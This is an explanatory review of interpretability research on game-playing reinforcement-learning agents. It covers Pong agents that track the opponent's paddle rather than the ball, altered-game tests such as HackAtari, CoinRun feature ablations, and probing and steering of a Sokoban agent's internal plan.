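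In June 2026, Maier and colleagues proposed testing explanation methods on a system whose workings are fully known. They rebuilt the Atari console as a program that gradients can flow through. In Space Invaders, the joystick moves the player's cannon, yet the plain gradient from the joystick to the screen was zero everywhere, because the console stores the cannon's position as a whole number. Someone reading a gradient map would wrongly conclude that the joystick has no effect. When they replaced the whole-number position with a smooth approximation, the gradient was nonzero only at the cannon. They have not yet used this test to rank saliency methods or applied it to a trained agent.

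## Pong: does the agent follow the ball or the opponent?

An agent can return the ball in Pong by comparing the height of its paddle with the height of the ball. Because the opponent follows the ball, the agent can also compare its paddle's height with that of the opponent's paddle. Both comparisons are spatial relations, so using either would fit the common account, but only the ball's height determines where the agent's paddle has to be. When researchers altered the game so that the opponent stopped following the ball, most of the agents they tested went from winning easily to losing badly.

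### Why the score hardly separates the two

The game moves the opponent's paddle down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above it, with a small delay. This produces the 99.6 percent correlation reported in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, which Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues measured in random play. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere in a court 156 pixels high, its height has a standard deviation of about 45 pixels. A linear guess from the opponent's height then has a typical error of

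45 · √(1 − 0.996²) ≈ 4 pixels.

The paddle is 16 pixels high and the ball 4, so they touch whenever their centres are within 10 pixels. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an agent that placed its paddle at the guessed height would miss about one ball in 80. The correlation may be lower in a good player's faster rallies, but the agent would still return most balls.

The opponent's paddle is also easier to see than the ball. It covers 64 screen pixels to the ball's 8, and the ball flickers. Delfosse's team suggests that this makes the paddle the more reliable guide.

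An agent has some reason to locate the ball exactly. The opponent easily reaches flat shots, so to win a point the agent usually has to hit the ball with the outer three pixels at either end of its paddle. But agents trained with access to the opponent's position scored about the same as agents trained without it, averaging 17.2 and 17.5 respectively.

Agents trained with an added bonus for keeping the paddle close to the ball did not rely on the opponent.

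### An agent with readable relations

Greydanus and colleagues had already noticed that, oddly, the saliency maps of a strong Pong agent showed it attending mainly to its own paddle. This doesn't indicate whether the agent follows the ball or the opponent, because its paddle is part of both relations. The observation would also fit an agent that has learned a fixed series of moves that beats this opponent.

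Delfosse's team found the reliance on the opponent with a type of agent they call SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents), which works in steps that a person can inspect:

1. OCAtari supplies each object's type, size, colour, and current and previous position.
2. Functions written by the researchers turn these into relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects, and into other quantities, such as an object's velocity.
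3. A small network with two hidden layers of 64 units learns to choose actions from these numbers.
4. An algorithm converts the trained network into a decision tree, which chooses a move by a series of yes-or-no tests.

For any screen, one can follow the tests that led to the move. In Skiing, for example, the agent steered right because its horizontal distance to the left flag was more than 15 pixels. In Pong, the tests used the vertical distance between the two paddles and little information about the ball.

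The team then removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained the agent again. The new agent played well in both ordinary Pong and a version with an invisible opponent, so the ball and the agent's own paddle are enough to win.

This shows what the decision tree does, but not that an agent trained on images computes the same thing. The researchers chose the relations that SCoBots can use, while a convolutional network has to build its own. Each convolutional unit also covers too little of the screen to include both paddles, so the network could compare them only from the fully connected layer onward.

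The team also tested whether a network needs to be given explicit relations. With only the objects' own properties as input, the decision trees got worse in six of nine games, while the networks from step 3 got clearly worse only in Seaquest. The team concludes that a network can recompute the relations from the positions. That is plausible, but a network could also do well by memorising arrangements of objects.

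### Hiding or freezing the opponent

To test whether image-based agents also rely on the opponent, Delfosse's team made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. PPO and DQN agents that had mastered the ordinary game fell to the level of random play. Their saliency maps had marked the ball and both paddles as important, but did not indicate that the agents would fail when the opponent was invisible.

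Freezing the opponent is a better test than hiding it, because every object stays on the screen and the picture is more familiar to the agent. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested six kinds of agent this way. Their program, HackAtari, reads the ball's horizontal speed from the console's memory. While the ball is moving towards the agent, the program keeps resetting the opponent's vertical position to its previous value, so the opponent stands still. The opponent follows the ball again once the ball is no longer moving towards the agent.

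None of the agents had trained on the altered game. The team tested each kind in 30 games, and the table gives the average after leaving out the highest and lowest quarter of the scores:

| Agent | Ordinary Pong | Opponent frozen while the ball approaches |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN, which also rewards less predictable play | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN, which makes several learning updates in a row | 19 | −18 |
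| C51, which estimates a range of future scores | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

A game ends when one side reaches 21 points, so DQN went from winning about 21 to 2 to losing about 6 to 21. The altered game shouldn't be harder, since the ball is as visible as before and the opponent moves less. People who had practised the ordinary game did better in the altered one, but they always played the altered version last, so some of their improvement may have come from practice.

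IMPALA is the exception, with two scores close enough that the difference may be due to chance, but it was also far from the best player of ordinary Pong. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its training procedure may explain its robustness, and they also credit changes of architecture in general. The evidence for architecture is unclear because they describe IMPALA in the main text as the only agent with a more complex network, but say in an appendix that their own PPO agents have an IMPALA-style network too. If the appendix is right, PPO's collapse is evidence against architecture as the explanation.

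### How much reliance does a collapse show?

An agent may lose badly in the altered game without ignoring the ball. Suppose it aims its paddle at a weighted average of the two heights:

aim = w · ball + (1 − w) · opponent

In ordinary play the heights are nearly equal, so every value of w gives nearly the same aim. When the opponent stands still, the aim is off by (1 − w) times the distance between opponent and ball. This table compares four agents when the opponent is 4 pixels from the ball, as in ordinary play, and when it is frozen 40 pixels away:

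| Weight on the ball, w | Error, opponent 4 pixels away | Error, opponent 40 pixels away | Result with the frozen opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Returns the ball |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 4 | Returns the ball |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 12 | Misses |
| 0 | 4 | 40 | Misses |

An agent that relies mostly on the ball can therefore fail almost as often as one that ignores it. The scores show that most of these agents depend on the opponent enough to hurt their play, but they don't show that the agents have learned nothing else.

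The collapse also doesn't prove that the agents compute the distance between the paddles. An agent with separate units for familiar arrangements of all three objects would have the same trouble, because "ball high, opponent low" rarely occurs in ordinary play.

### Other altered games

Blüml and colleagues tested the agents on 17 games, with one to four alterations of each. For 15 of these alterations they also tested about 130 people, whose scores improved in all but two games, Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. The agents mostly got worse. Some of the results bear on how agents use relations:

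| Game and alteration | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Boxing, positions switched | 92 → 47 | 99 → 57 | 94 → 94 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Breakout, all bricks red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
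| Kangaroo, no enemies or falling coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 5,916 → 268 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 |

Boxing comes closest to testing whether an agent tracks relative position. An agent that tracked only the other boxer's position relative to its own should still play well when the two switch places. IMPALA did, but DQN and PPO lost about half their score. DQN's drop in Space Invaders after a shift of 3 pixels also suggests that it depends on exact positions, though PPO's much smaller drop shows that not every agent does.

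Agents' scores in Freeway depend heavily on where the cars stop. When another version stopped the cars at the edge, PPO scored 39, better than in the ordinary game, while IMPALA's score fell to 11. A single alteration is therefore a poor basis for saying whether an agent has learned to avoid cars.

The results in Kangaroo and Seaquest have a simpler explanation than a mistaken relation. The agents may represent enemies well but not have learned how to score without them. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to its child, but agents tend to collect points by punching monkeys instead. In Seaquest, an agent without enemies to shoot has to rescue divers, and the DQN agent that Zahavy and colleagues studied had never learned to collect the six it needed for the big bonus.

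The Breakout results also qualify an earlier finding by Beylier and colleagues (2025), whose DQN agents failed almost completely when the bricks were recoloured. This DQN agent did no worse with red bricks. The two teams used different agents and may have used different colours, so how much a DQN depends on the bricks' appearance probably varies.

Agents that receive a list of objects instead of an image coped well with changes of colour, as one would expect. SCoBots lost less than 30 percent of their performance in 9 of the 15 games. But most changes to how a game works hurt the performance of all the object-based agents.

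### Removing the background

An agent may rely less on the opponent if it receives a simpler picture. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, blanked out everything on the screen except the objects and trained PPO agents on the result. They tried four kinds of picture:

- Object masks keep the objects as they look in the game.
- Binary masks replace each object with a white rectangle.
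- Class masks give each type of object its own shade.
- Planes put each type of object in a separate image.

All four inputs keep the opponent in view, so the agent could still follow it. They were compared with ordinary greyscale images and a list of the objects' properties, such as their positions. Every agent scored the maximum of 21 in ordinary Pong.

| Input | Opponent frozen | Opponent hidden |
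|---|---|---|
| Ordinary greyscale image | −4.4 | not reported |
| Object masks | 20.0 | 21.0 |
| Binary masks | 11.3 | 21.0 |
| Class masks | 8.3 | 21.0 |
| Planes | 12.4 | 21.0 |
| List of object properties | −21.0 | −20.9 |

The agent given the list of object properties lost nearly every point in both altered games. It received the ball's exact position but failed to use it, so an agent can rely on the shortcut even when it has no trouble detecting objects.

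With object masks, the shortcut almost disappeared. The other masked agents played perfectly without a visible opponent but dropped points when the opponent stood in the wrong place, so a network can apparently be able to follow the ball and still be misled by the opponent's position. The results also vary widely, with a 95 percent interval of −2 to 20 for binary masks. There were only three trained agents per input, and some may have learned to follow the ball and others the opponent.

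Blüml and colleagues attribute the improvement to the masks, which direct the agent to objects, and to the convolutional layers, which favour things that are close together, such as the ball and the paddle it bounces off. The sizes of the receptive fields are consistent with this bias towards nearby things. However, the agent with ordinary images has convolutional layers too, so locality can't explain why the masked agents did better.

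The blank background may be the more important part. Norton found that subtracting the constant part of the screen kept many more units active in networks with random filters and sped up learning. Masks remove nearly the same part, which could help a network learn from something as small as the ball. Nobody has tested this explanation for the frozen opponent.

The greyscale agent in this study also did much better against the frozen opponent than the PPO agent in the HackAtari tests, which scored −15. The greyscale agent had trained for 40 million frames, compared with the PPO agent's 200 million. Longer training might increase an agent's reliance on the opponent, but the test conditions also differed, so this comparison can't show that it does.

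Agents can also learn from ordinary images to play without relying on the opponent. According to Blüml and colleagues, earlier work found that deep agents trained directly on the altered versions of Pong reach the same scores as in the ordinary game. The network can therefore use the ball, but the ordinary reward doesn't require it to.

Masking only partly solves the problem. In River Raid, where the player flies along a river, the masks hide the banks. When the river was straightened, the agent with object masks fell from 7,939 points to 2,904, while the greyscale agent fell from 7,849 to 6,689.

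### When attention to each object arises

If an agent comes to rely on the opponent, it must do so at some point in training. Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf (2024), in *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*, followed A2C agents through training on three versions of Pong that they had built themselves:

| Version | Balls | Points |
|---|---|---|
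| Ordinary | One | As usual |
| Distractor | Two | Only the first ball brings points |
| Two useful balls | Two | The first as usual; the second gives 1 point when the agent returns it and takes 1 away when it gets past |

Their measure builds on relevance propagation. They first find the units in the last hidden layer that together account for 90 percent of the relevance, then trace each one back to the pixels separately to see which objects it draws on. An ordinary saliency map would mix the contributions of all the units together.

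This makes it possible to count combinations of objects. A unit counts as attending to the ball and the agent's paddle together if both receive more than a quarter of the relevance of the object it draws on most, and no other object receives any. The team found three common patterns in agents that had finished training:

- the ball or balls alone
- the ball or balls with the agent's own paddle
- the ball or balls with the opponent's paddle

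The combination one would expect from the shortcut, both paddles without the ball, isn't among them. But this is weak evidence that the agents don't use the shortcut, because one unit could follow the opponent and another the agent's own paddle, and the output layer could subtract one from the other. As with any saliency map, relevance on two objects doesn't show that a unit compares them. The team also left out all frames in which objects overlap, so the measure provides little information about contact.

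A behavioural test supports the measure as a guide to single objects. Both balls travelled towards the agent and arrived at the same moment, too far apart for the paddle to reach both. Across 100 such pairs of paths, agents that attended more to one ball also tended to go for it. Agents from the distractor version still paid some attention to the useless ball, and sometimes played it.

In all three versions, attention to the agent's own paddle appeared late in training, at about the time the score began to rise. This makes sense because the agent needs to know where its paddle is before it can move it to the right place. The timing is also the best evidence so far on when a relation that guides action might form. But the curves for this stage combine every group of objects that includes the agent's paddle, so they can't show whether the agent was learning to compare its paddle with the ball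 or with the opponent.

In November 2025, Beylier and colleagues extended the method and used the same 50 screens throughout training, so any change in attention had to come from the network's weights. They also trained agents on a custom Pong with different rewards, and found that the reward shaped both what the agents attended to and how they played. This fits the effect of the bonus for staying close to the ball.

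The 2024 study averages relevance over an object's pixels, ignoring those with zero relevance, while the 2025 study uses the total. If the ball covers 2 pixels with a relevance of 0.3 each and a paddle covers 12 pixels with 0.1 each, the ball has the higher average (0.3 against 0.1), but the paddle has the higher total (1.2 against 0.6). The choice of measure alone can therefore determine whether an agent appears to attend more to the ball, so changes over time and differences between agents are safer to interpret than the ranking of objects.

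### From Breakout to Pong

Another way to test for a general relation is to switch to a different game. In both Breakout and Pong, the player has to line up a paddle with a ball, but the paddle moves sideways in Breakout and up and down in Pong. *A Theory of Relation Learning and Cross-Domain Generalization* (Doumas, Puebla and colleagues, 2022) compared a DQN with a model that learns explicit relations between objects. After learning Breakout, the relational model could play Pong on its first attempt by treating the two games as analogous. The DQN did not transfer in this way.

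This shows that a DQN doesn't learn "line up the paddle with the ball" as a rule it can apply anywhere, though it may still represent the relation within Breakout. Suppose its last hidden layer encodes the horizontal offset between ball and paddle perfectly. In Pong, the ball is nearly always to the left of the agent's paddle, so even if the network recognised the new paddle, this offset would keep leading to the same move. It probably wouldn't recognise the paddle, because the fully connected layer has separate weights for each location and the Breakout paddle is always at the bottom of the screen.

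### What would settle the question

An agent that loses to a frozen opponent may encode the offset between ball and paddle without using it, may never have learned to encode it, or may use a mixture of the ball and the opponent. The scores best fit a mixture for at least some agents. Agents given binary masks, class masks or planes returned the ball when no opponent was visible but did worse when the opponent was misplaced. The greyscale agent in the same study averaged −4.4 against the frozen opponent, far above the −21 of the agent that received only a list of properties. All three explanations remain possible for the agents that fell to −15 or lower.

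One could distinguish them by moving one object at a time and recording the last hidden layer. In a standard DQN, the preference for moving up over moving down is a weighted sum of that layer's activations h, so a change Δh in the activations changes the preference by

(w_up − w_down) · Δh,

where w_up and w_down are the output weights of the two actions. An experimenter could take many screens and shift only the ball, by the same amount in all four stacked frames so that its apparent speed stays the same. Repeating this with only the opponent would give the following results:

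| Explanation | Shifting only the ball | Shifting only the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Offset encoded but not used | Activations change with the offset; the preference doesn't | The preference changes |
| Offset never encoded | No change in activations that tracks the offset | The preference changes |
| Mixture | The preference changes | The preference changes |

As with a probe, the activations should be compared with those of an untrained copy of the network and tested by moving the ball and the agent's paddle together. The changes in preference would also give a rough estimate of the weight w on the ball.

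None of these studies reports such a measurement. He and colleagues came closest by training probes to predict the ball's landing height from the last hidden layer of DQN agents for Pong. But the opponent moved normally in the games they used, so the probes may have relied partly on the opponent's paddle, as the agents may have too.

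## CoinRun and Sokoban: changing what the network encodes

Altering a game can show which objects an agent depends on, but not where the network encodes them. To find that out, researchers have to change the network itself. Two teams have done this outside Atari. One edited a CoinRun agent's weights so that it often ran into saws, and the other added numbers to a Sokoban agent's activations so that it took a longer route.

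### CoinRun

In CoinRun, the player runs and jumps past chasms, saws and enemies to reach a coin at the end of the level. A program generates each level at random, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few layouts. In 2020, interpretability researchers studied an agent they had trained on this game with PPO for about 2 billion steps. It failed on fewer than 1 percent of levels.

The network receives one colour image of 64×64 pixels and has no memory, so the game shows the player's speed as two grey squares in the corner of the image. The network has five convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. It outputs a score for each of nine actions and an estimate of future reward. The coin is the only reward, so this estimate is roughly the probability that the agent will finish the level, with a small discount for delay.

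The team mostly analysed the third convolutional layer, where they found features for objects. The lower layers seemed to respond to memorised patterns of colour, and the higher ones to hard-to-interpret mixtures of objects. If the filters move one position at a time, a unit in the third layer covers 24×24 input pixels, or about a seventh of the image.

### From 32 channels to a few objects

The third layer has 32 channels, each a map of one filter's responses. The team first calculated how much each activation contributes to the estimate of future reward, using a method called integrated gradients. Let a be the list of the layer's activations and F(a) the estimate that the rest of the network computes from them. The contribution of activation aᵢ is

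aᵢ · (average of ∂F/∂aᵢ while all activations grow from zero to their actual values).

The gradient is averaged because its value at a single point can misstate an activation's contribution. Suppose the estimate rises with an activation at a slope of 1 until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. If the activation is 2, the gradient there is zero, which suggests that the activation contributes nothing. But the average gradient between 0 and 2 is ½, so the contribution is 2 · ½ = 1. The contributions of all the activations add up to F(a) − F(0), the difference between the actual estimate and the estimate with the layer's activations set to zero. Replacing F with the score of an action gives the contributions to that score.

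The team then reduced the 32 channels to a few features. They collected the contributions at every position of the map on a few thousand screens, and approximated each position's 32 numbers as a sum of a few fixed patterns of 32 weights. This method, non-negative matrix factorisation, allows patterns to be added but not subtracted, so the team first separated the positive and negative contributions. Most of the patterns had nearly all their weight on a single channel.

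The team named each pattern by looking at the image patches that activated it most. In one example, the four patterns responded to saws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or an enemy moving right. These labels are incomplete. For example, the coin pattern also responded to one of the speed squares in the corner when the agent was running right at full speed.

The features helped explain some of the network's mistakes. At one point the estimate rose from 95 to 98 percent for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. At another point it fell from 94 to 85 percent, mainly because the crouching agent activated the saw feature.

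The sign of a contribution is harder to interpret. On one screen, the saw feature contributed positively at one position and negatively at the next. The team's best guess is that this happens when objects tend to appear together. If the estimate should rise by 2 points when the end of the level comes into view, the network can add 1 for the coin and 1 for the long wall beside it, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall.

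### Blinding the agent to saws

To test whether the agent uses these features, the team removed them one at a time. If v is the pattern for a feature, the matrix

P = I − v·vᵀ / ‖v‖²

deletes the part of the activations that lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. The team built P into the weights of the next layer. Because v is nearly a single channel, this is almost the same as cutting that channel's connections to the next layer.

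They then tested each version of the network on 10,000 levels and recorded which object had ended each failed attempt:

| Network | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Without the saw feature | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Without the left-moving enemy feature | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

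This is strong evidence that the agent uses both features. Each edit serves as a control for the other, because general damage to the network would have raised failures of every kind. Removing the feature for left-moving enemies had the only side effect, raising failures from right-moving enemies about eightfold. The team points out that enemies can change direction, which may explain this.

The edit only partly blinded the agent to saws. When the team made the saws invisible, the original network failed on 32.2 percent of levels because of them. By that measure, the edit removed about 40 percent of the agent's ability to avoid saws, and repeating it could remove only about 50 percent without harming other abilities. The network must therefore have other ways of detecting saws. An Atari agent could also have more than one way of detecting an object, so if removing a filter such as the one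 that follows the submarine in Seaquest had little effect, this wouldn't prove that the agent ignores the filter.

### Do varied levels make features readable?

The CoinRun team propose a diversity hypothesis to explain why they found such clear features. It holds that a network tends to develop readable features for one aspect of a game, such as its objects or its fine visual detail, when, and only when, that aspect varies enough during training. A network trained on the same few layouts can memorise them, but one trained on constantly changing arrangements of objects needs features that work in any arrangement. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects but not how they look, and the readable features were the ones for objects, which fits the hypothesis.

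To test the idea, the team trained networks on different numbers of levels, with two networks for each number. Two researchers then rated eight features of each network. They judged whether a feature kept to the same kind of object and whether its contribution made sense. The table gives averages:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated readable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
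| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All the networks completed more than 99 percent of the levels they had trained on, so the difference isn't due to poor play during training. But the ratings are noisy. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5 percent of the features as readable and the other 8.75 percent. The researchers weren't told how many levels each network had trained on, but they could partly guess it from how smoothly the network's estimate of future reward rose. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. The team calls the hypothesis "highly unproven".

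Another of their results doesn't fit it well. Images optimised to excite a unit showed only clouds of colour above the first layer, even in the network trained on varied levels, and training with randomly generated pictures of the objects didn't help. Such images had also been mostly unreadable for Atari agents. The team thinks simple visual shortcuts, such as a few pixels in a certain arrangement, may be enough to play CoinRun.

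It isn't obvious what the hypothesis predicts for Atari. An Atari agent trains on one game with a fixed background, but the objects can appear in many arrangements. In Seaquest, the submarine moves all over the screen among changing enemies, so a readable submarine filter is unsurprising. We would expect fewer readable features in games where the agent can repeat the same route. In the CoinRun network trained on 100 levels, the estimate rose smoothly during a level, as if the network had memorised how many steps were left, and the features focused on irrelevant background details. Atrey and colleagues similarly suggested that their Amidar agent used the displayed score to track its progress along its route.

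A direct test would be to train the standard Atari network on many altered versions of one game and compare its features with those of a network trained on the original game. Until someone does this, the clear object features in CoinRun are weak evidence that Atari agents have similar features.

### A network that keeps a map of the board

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless move, such as pushing a box into a corner, can make the level impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studies an agent that plays a version with an 8×8 board, four boxes and four targets.

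For each square of the board, the agent receives seven numbers, one of which is 1 and indicates what is there, such as a wall, a box or an empty target, so it doesn't have to find objects in a picture. The network has an encoder followed by three convolutional layers with memory, each of which holds 32 numbers for every square. All three layers run three times before every move, and each layer starts from the state its last run ended in. The filters cover only 3×3 squares, but the network also feeds a summary of the whole board back to every square, so a square's 32 numbers can depend on distant parts of the board.

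The agent trained on 900,000 levels and solved 97.3 percent of unseen ones. It solved more of the difficult levels when the team made it stand still for a few steps at the start. This suggested that it was using the extra time to plan, so the team looked for a plan inside the network.

### Reading the plan square by square

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict two things about each square:

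- whether the agent will step onto the square later in the level and, if so, from which direction it will do so next
- whether the agent will push a box off the square and, if so, in which direction the next one will go

Each has five possible answers, the four directions and "never". The correct answers come from what the agent went on to do.

The smaller probes received only the 32 numbers at the square itself, and the larger ones also received those of the eight neighbouring squares. As a baseline, the team trained probes of both sizes on the agent's input instead of its activations. A probe for boxes could be right about nine times out of ten by always answering "never", so the team calculated F1 separately for each answer. These are the averages over the five answers, worked out from the published scores:

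| Quantity and probe | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's steps, one square | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Agent's steps, 3×3 squares | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Box pushes, one square | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Box pushes, 3×3 squares | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

A probe that receives 32 numbers from a single square can't work out a route through the maze, so the network must have already done so. Giving the probe the neighbouring squares as well roughly doubles the baseline's scores, because those squares show nearby walls and boxes, but it adds much less to the scores for the network. The network therefore stores most of the information about what will happen on a square at that square.

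All three layers encode both quantities, without a clear progression by depth. The second layer encodes box pushes slightly better than the third. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network refines the same plan from layer to layer. When they made the agent stand still for five steps, the extra runs of the network improved the probes' predictions, as we would expect if the network was refining its plan.

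The team also tested whether the network encodes a plan as a list of moves, such as "left, left, up". Probes that received a whole layer predicted the action a given number of steps ahead only slightly better than the baseline did. The network therefore seems to encode its plan as directions on the squares of the board rather than as a list of moves.

They did not report probing an untrained network, but probed the agent at 50 points early in training. Probe scores rose mostly near the start, around the time the agent began to benefit from standing still. This suggests that training produced the plans, but some of the rise may have another cause. The correct answers depend on the agent's own later moves, which may be harder to predict early in training, whatever the network encodes.

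### Steering the agent

To change the plan, Bush and colleagues used the weights of the small probes. If w is the probe's list of 32 weights for an answer such as "left", and g is the network's state at a square, the intervention replaces g with

g′ = g + w.

The researchers designed one set of levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and another in which it could push a box to its target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent chose the short route. The researchers then added the vector for "never" at the squares of the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the first square of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the test with random vectors of similar length.

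| Layer changed | Agent's path, probe | Agent's path, random | Box route, probe | Box route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did better than one might expect, possibly because disturbing the squares on the short path is sometimes enough to make the agent avoid them. Their results varied widely between the five sets the team tried. The contrast is clearest for the box routes in the third layer, at 80.6 percent against 4.1 percent.

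In a further test, the team built 200 levels, each with a box and a target at the entrance to a corridor and another box and target at its end. Pushing the first box onto the nearest target blocks the corridor, and the agent failed all 200 levels unless it had time to stand still first. Adding a single direction to the plan, such as "the agent will step into the corridor", let it solve levels it would otherwise have failed. This is especially good evidence that the agent uses the plan, because merely disrupting a network is unlikely to make it play better.

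A layer can encode a plan well without being the best place to change it. In a nine-layer version of the agent, probes for box pushes were somewhat more accurate at layer 8 than at layer 6, but steering the boxes worked much better at layer 6. Bush and colleagues suggest that many layers represent the plan for the boxes but only one alters it.

### How the plan forms

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, 2025) analysed a separately trained network of the same type without relying on probes. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that 59 encode the future paths of boxes or the agent. For example, a channel might be active on every square from which a box will move right. Another eight mainly encode the current positions of targets, boxes or the agent.

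The weights between channels show how the network builds a path. It starts with short pieces next to the boxes and targets, then extends them about one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls add negative values, which spread back along a path and weaken it. If two paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. In a level with two equally good paths, both stayed active after the team removed the connections responsible for this suppression.

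The team also changed channels directly to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take. They compared the success rate with that of probes:

| What the team changed | Using channels | Using probes |
|---|---|---|
| Planned box movements | 86.3% | 82.5% |
| Planned agent movements | 53.2% | 20.7% |

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes find what predicts the agent's behaviour rather than what causes it, because the probes also give weight to channels that are only correlated with the plan. The results for agent movements support this conclusion. For box movements, the difference is about as large as the margins of error, so the probes seem to have found roughly what causes the behaviour.

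In another test, the team erased what the path channels had stored from one step to the next, which lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the 37 other channels, including those for objects, lowered it by only 10.5 percent. The agent may still need information about objects. The network receives the whole board again at every step, so it can recompute where the boxes are more quickly than it can recompute a long plan.

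Probes can also miss something that a network uses. An earlier analysis, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), found that the agent's plan affects its moves, but a probe did not detect any estimate of how good each plan was. Taufeeque and colleagues think that the strength of a path's activations partly serves as this estimate, since it determines which path the network selects.

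### Are these relations between objects?

The CoinRun edits show that the agent uses features for single kinds of entities, which supports the entity half of the common account. They provide little evidence on relations because the game's view follows the agent, keeping it in the middle of the image. A saw 10 pixels right of the middle is therefore 10 pixels right of the agent, and no layer has to compare their positions to find the offset. In Pong, the paddle and the ball both move, so the network has to compute the offset between them.

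Integrated gradients also can't identify a relation. Like saliency maps, they give each feature a share of the estimate, whether the features affect it jointly or separately. The CoinRun team includes relationships between objects in its list of abstract features that may need an entirely new approach.

The Sokoban case comes closer to a spatial relation between entities. A chain of directions from a box to a target indicates which target the box will go to, and it depends on the positions of both and on the walls between them. But the chain is a prediction about future moves, not an offset or a distance, and a target is more like a marked place than an entity in the sense used here.

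The clearest relation between two entities is encoded in the network's weights. To push a box down, the agent has to stand on the square above it. Taufeeque and colleagues found that a channel for the agent's downward moves copies the channel for downward box moves, shifted up by one square. The weights that make this copy encode a fixed spatial relation between agent and box that holds anywhere on the board. They are in a convolutional layer, whereas in the common account, relations are represented in the fully connected layers above. The fully connected part of this network mainly has to read off the next move.

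### Why the Atari network needs its own test

The standard Atari network differs from both networks in ways that matter for the results. Unlike the CoinRun agent, it trains on one fixed game, usually without a camera that keeps the player in the middle. Unlike the Sokoban agent, it has to find the objects in an image, processes each input only once and keeps nothing in memory between moves. It also has no layer with one position per square of the board. Its third convolutional layer has a 7×7 map, and its last hidden layer has no map.

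An agent may not need memory to form this kind of plan. Bush and colleagues found preliminary evidence of one in a Sokoban agent with 24 convolutional blocks and no memory. Probes for box pushes improved until about the tenth block, and probes for the agent's steps improved until about the sixteenth. The standard Atari network has only three convolutional layers, which leaves little room for such gradual refinement.

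The results also differed between games. When the team trained the original type of agent on a small version of Pac-Man, they found little evidence that it encoded the direction of its next step onto each square, as the Sokoban agent did. This direction was easier to decode when limited to the next 16 steps, but the team thinks even this is only correlated with what the agent plans. They report no attempt to steer the agent in this game.

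Bush and colleagues outline how their method could apply to Breakout. A researcher would guess what the agent plans, such as which bricks to remove with the next ten hits, and probe the network for that plan. The researcher would then check whether the plan develops like a tunnel through the wall, and finally change the plan to see whether the agent digs somewhere else.

Steering the last hidden layer can be a misleading test of whether that layer encodes a relation such as the offset between ball and paddle. A standard DQN's preference for "up" over "down" is a weighted sum of the layer's activations, so adding any vector that points in roughly the direction of those weights will move the paddle up. A probe's weights for "ball above paddle" may well point that way, because the agent usually moves up in that situation. Adding them to the layer could then move the paddle up even if the layer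 doesn't encode the offset.

Changing the activity in a convolutional layer would be more informative. An experimenter could move the ball's pattern of activity to a different height on the map, leave the paddle's pattern where it is, and check whether the agent moves its paddle to the ball's new height. Repeating this with the paddle at different heights would show whether the agent responds to the ball's height alone or to the difference between their heights.
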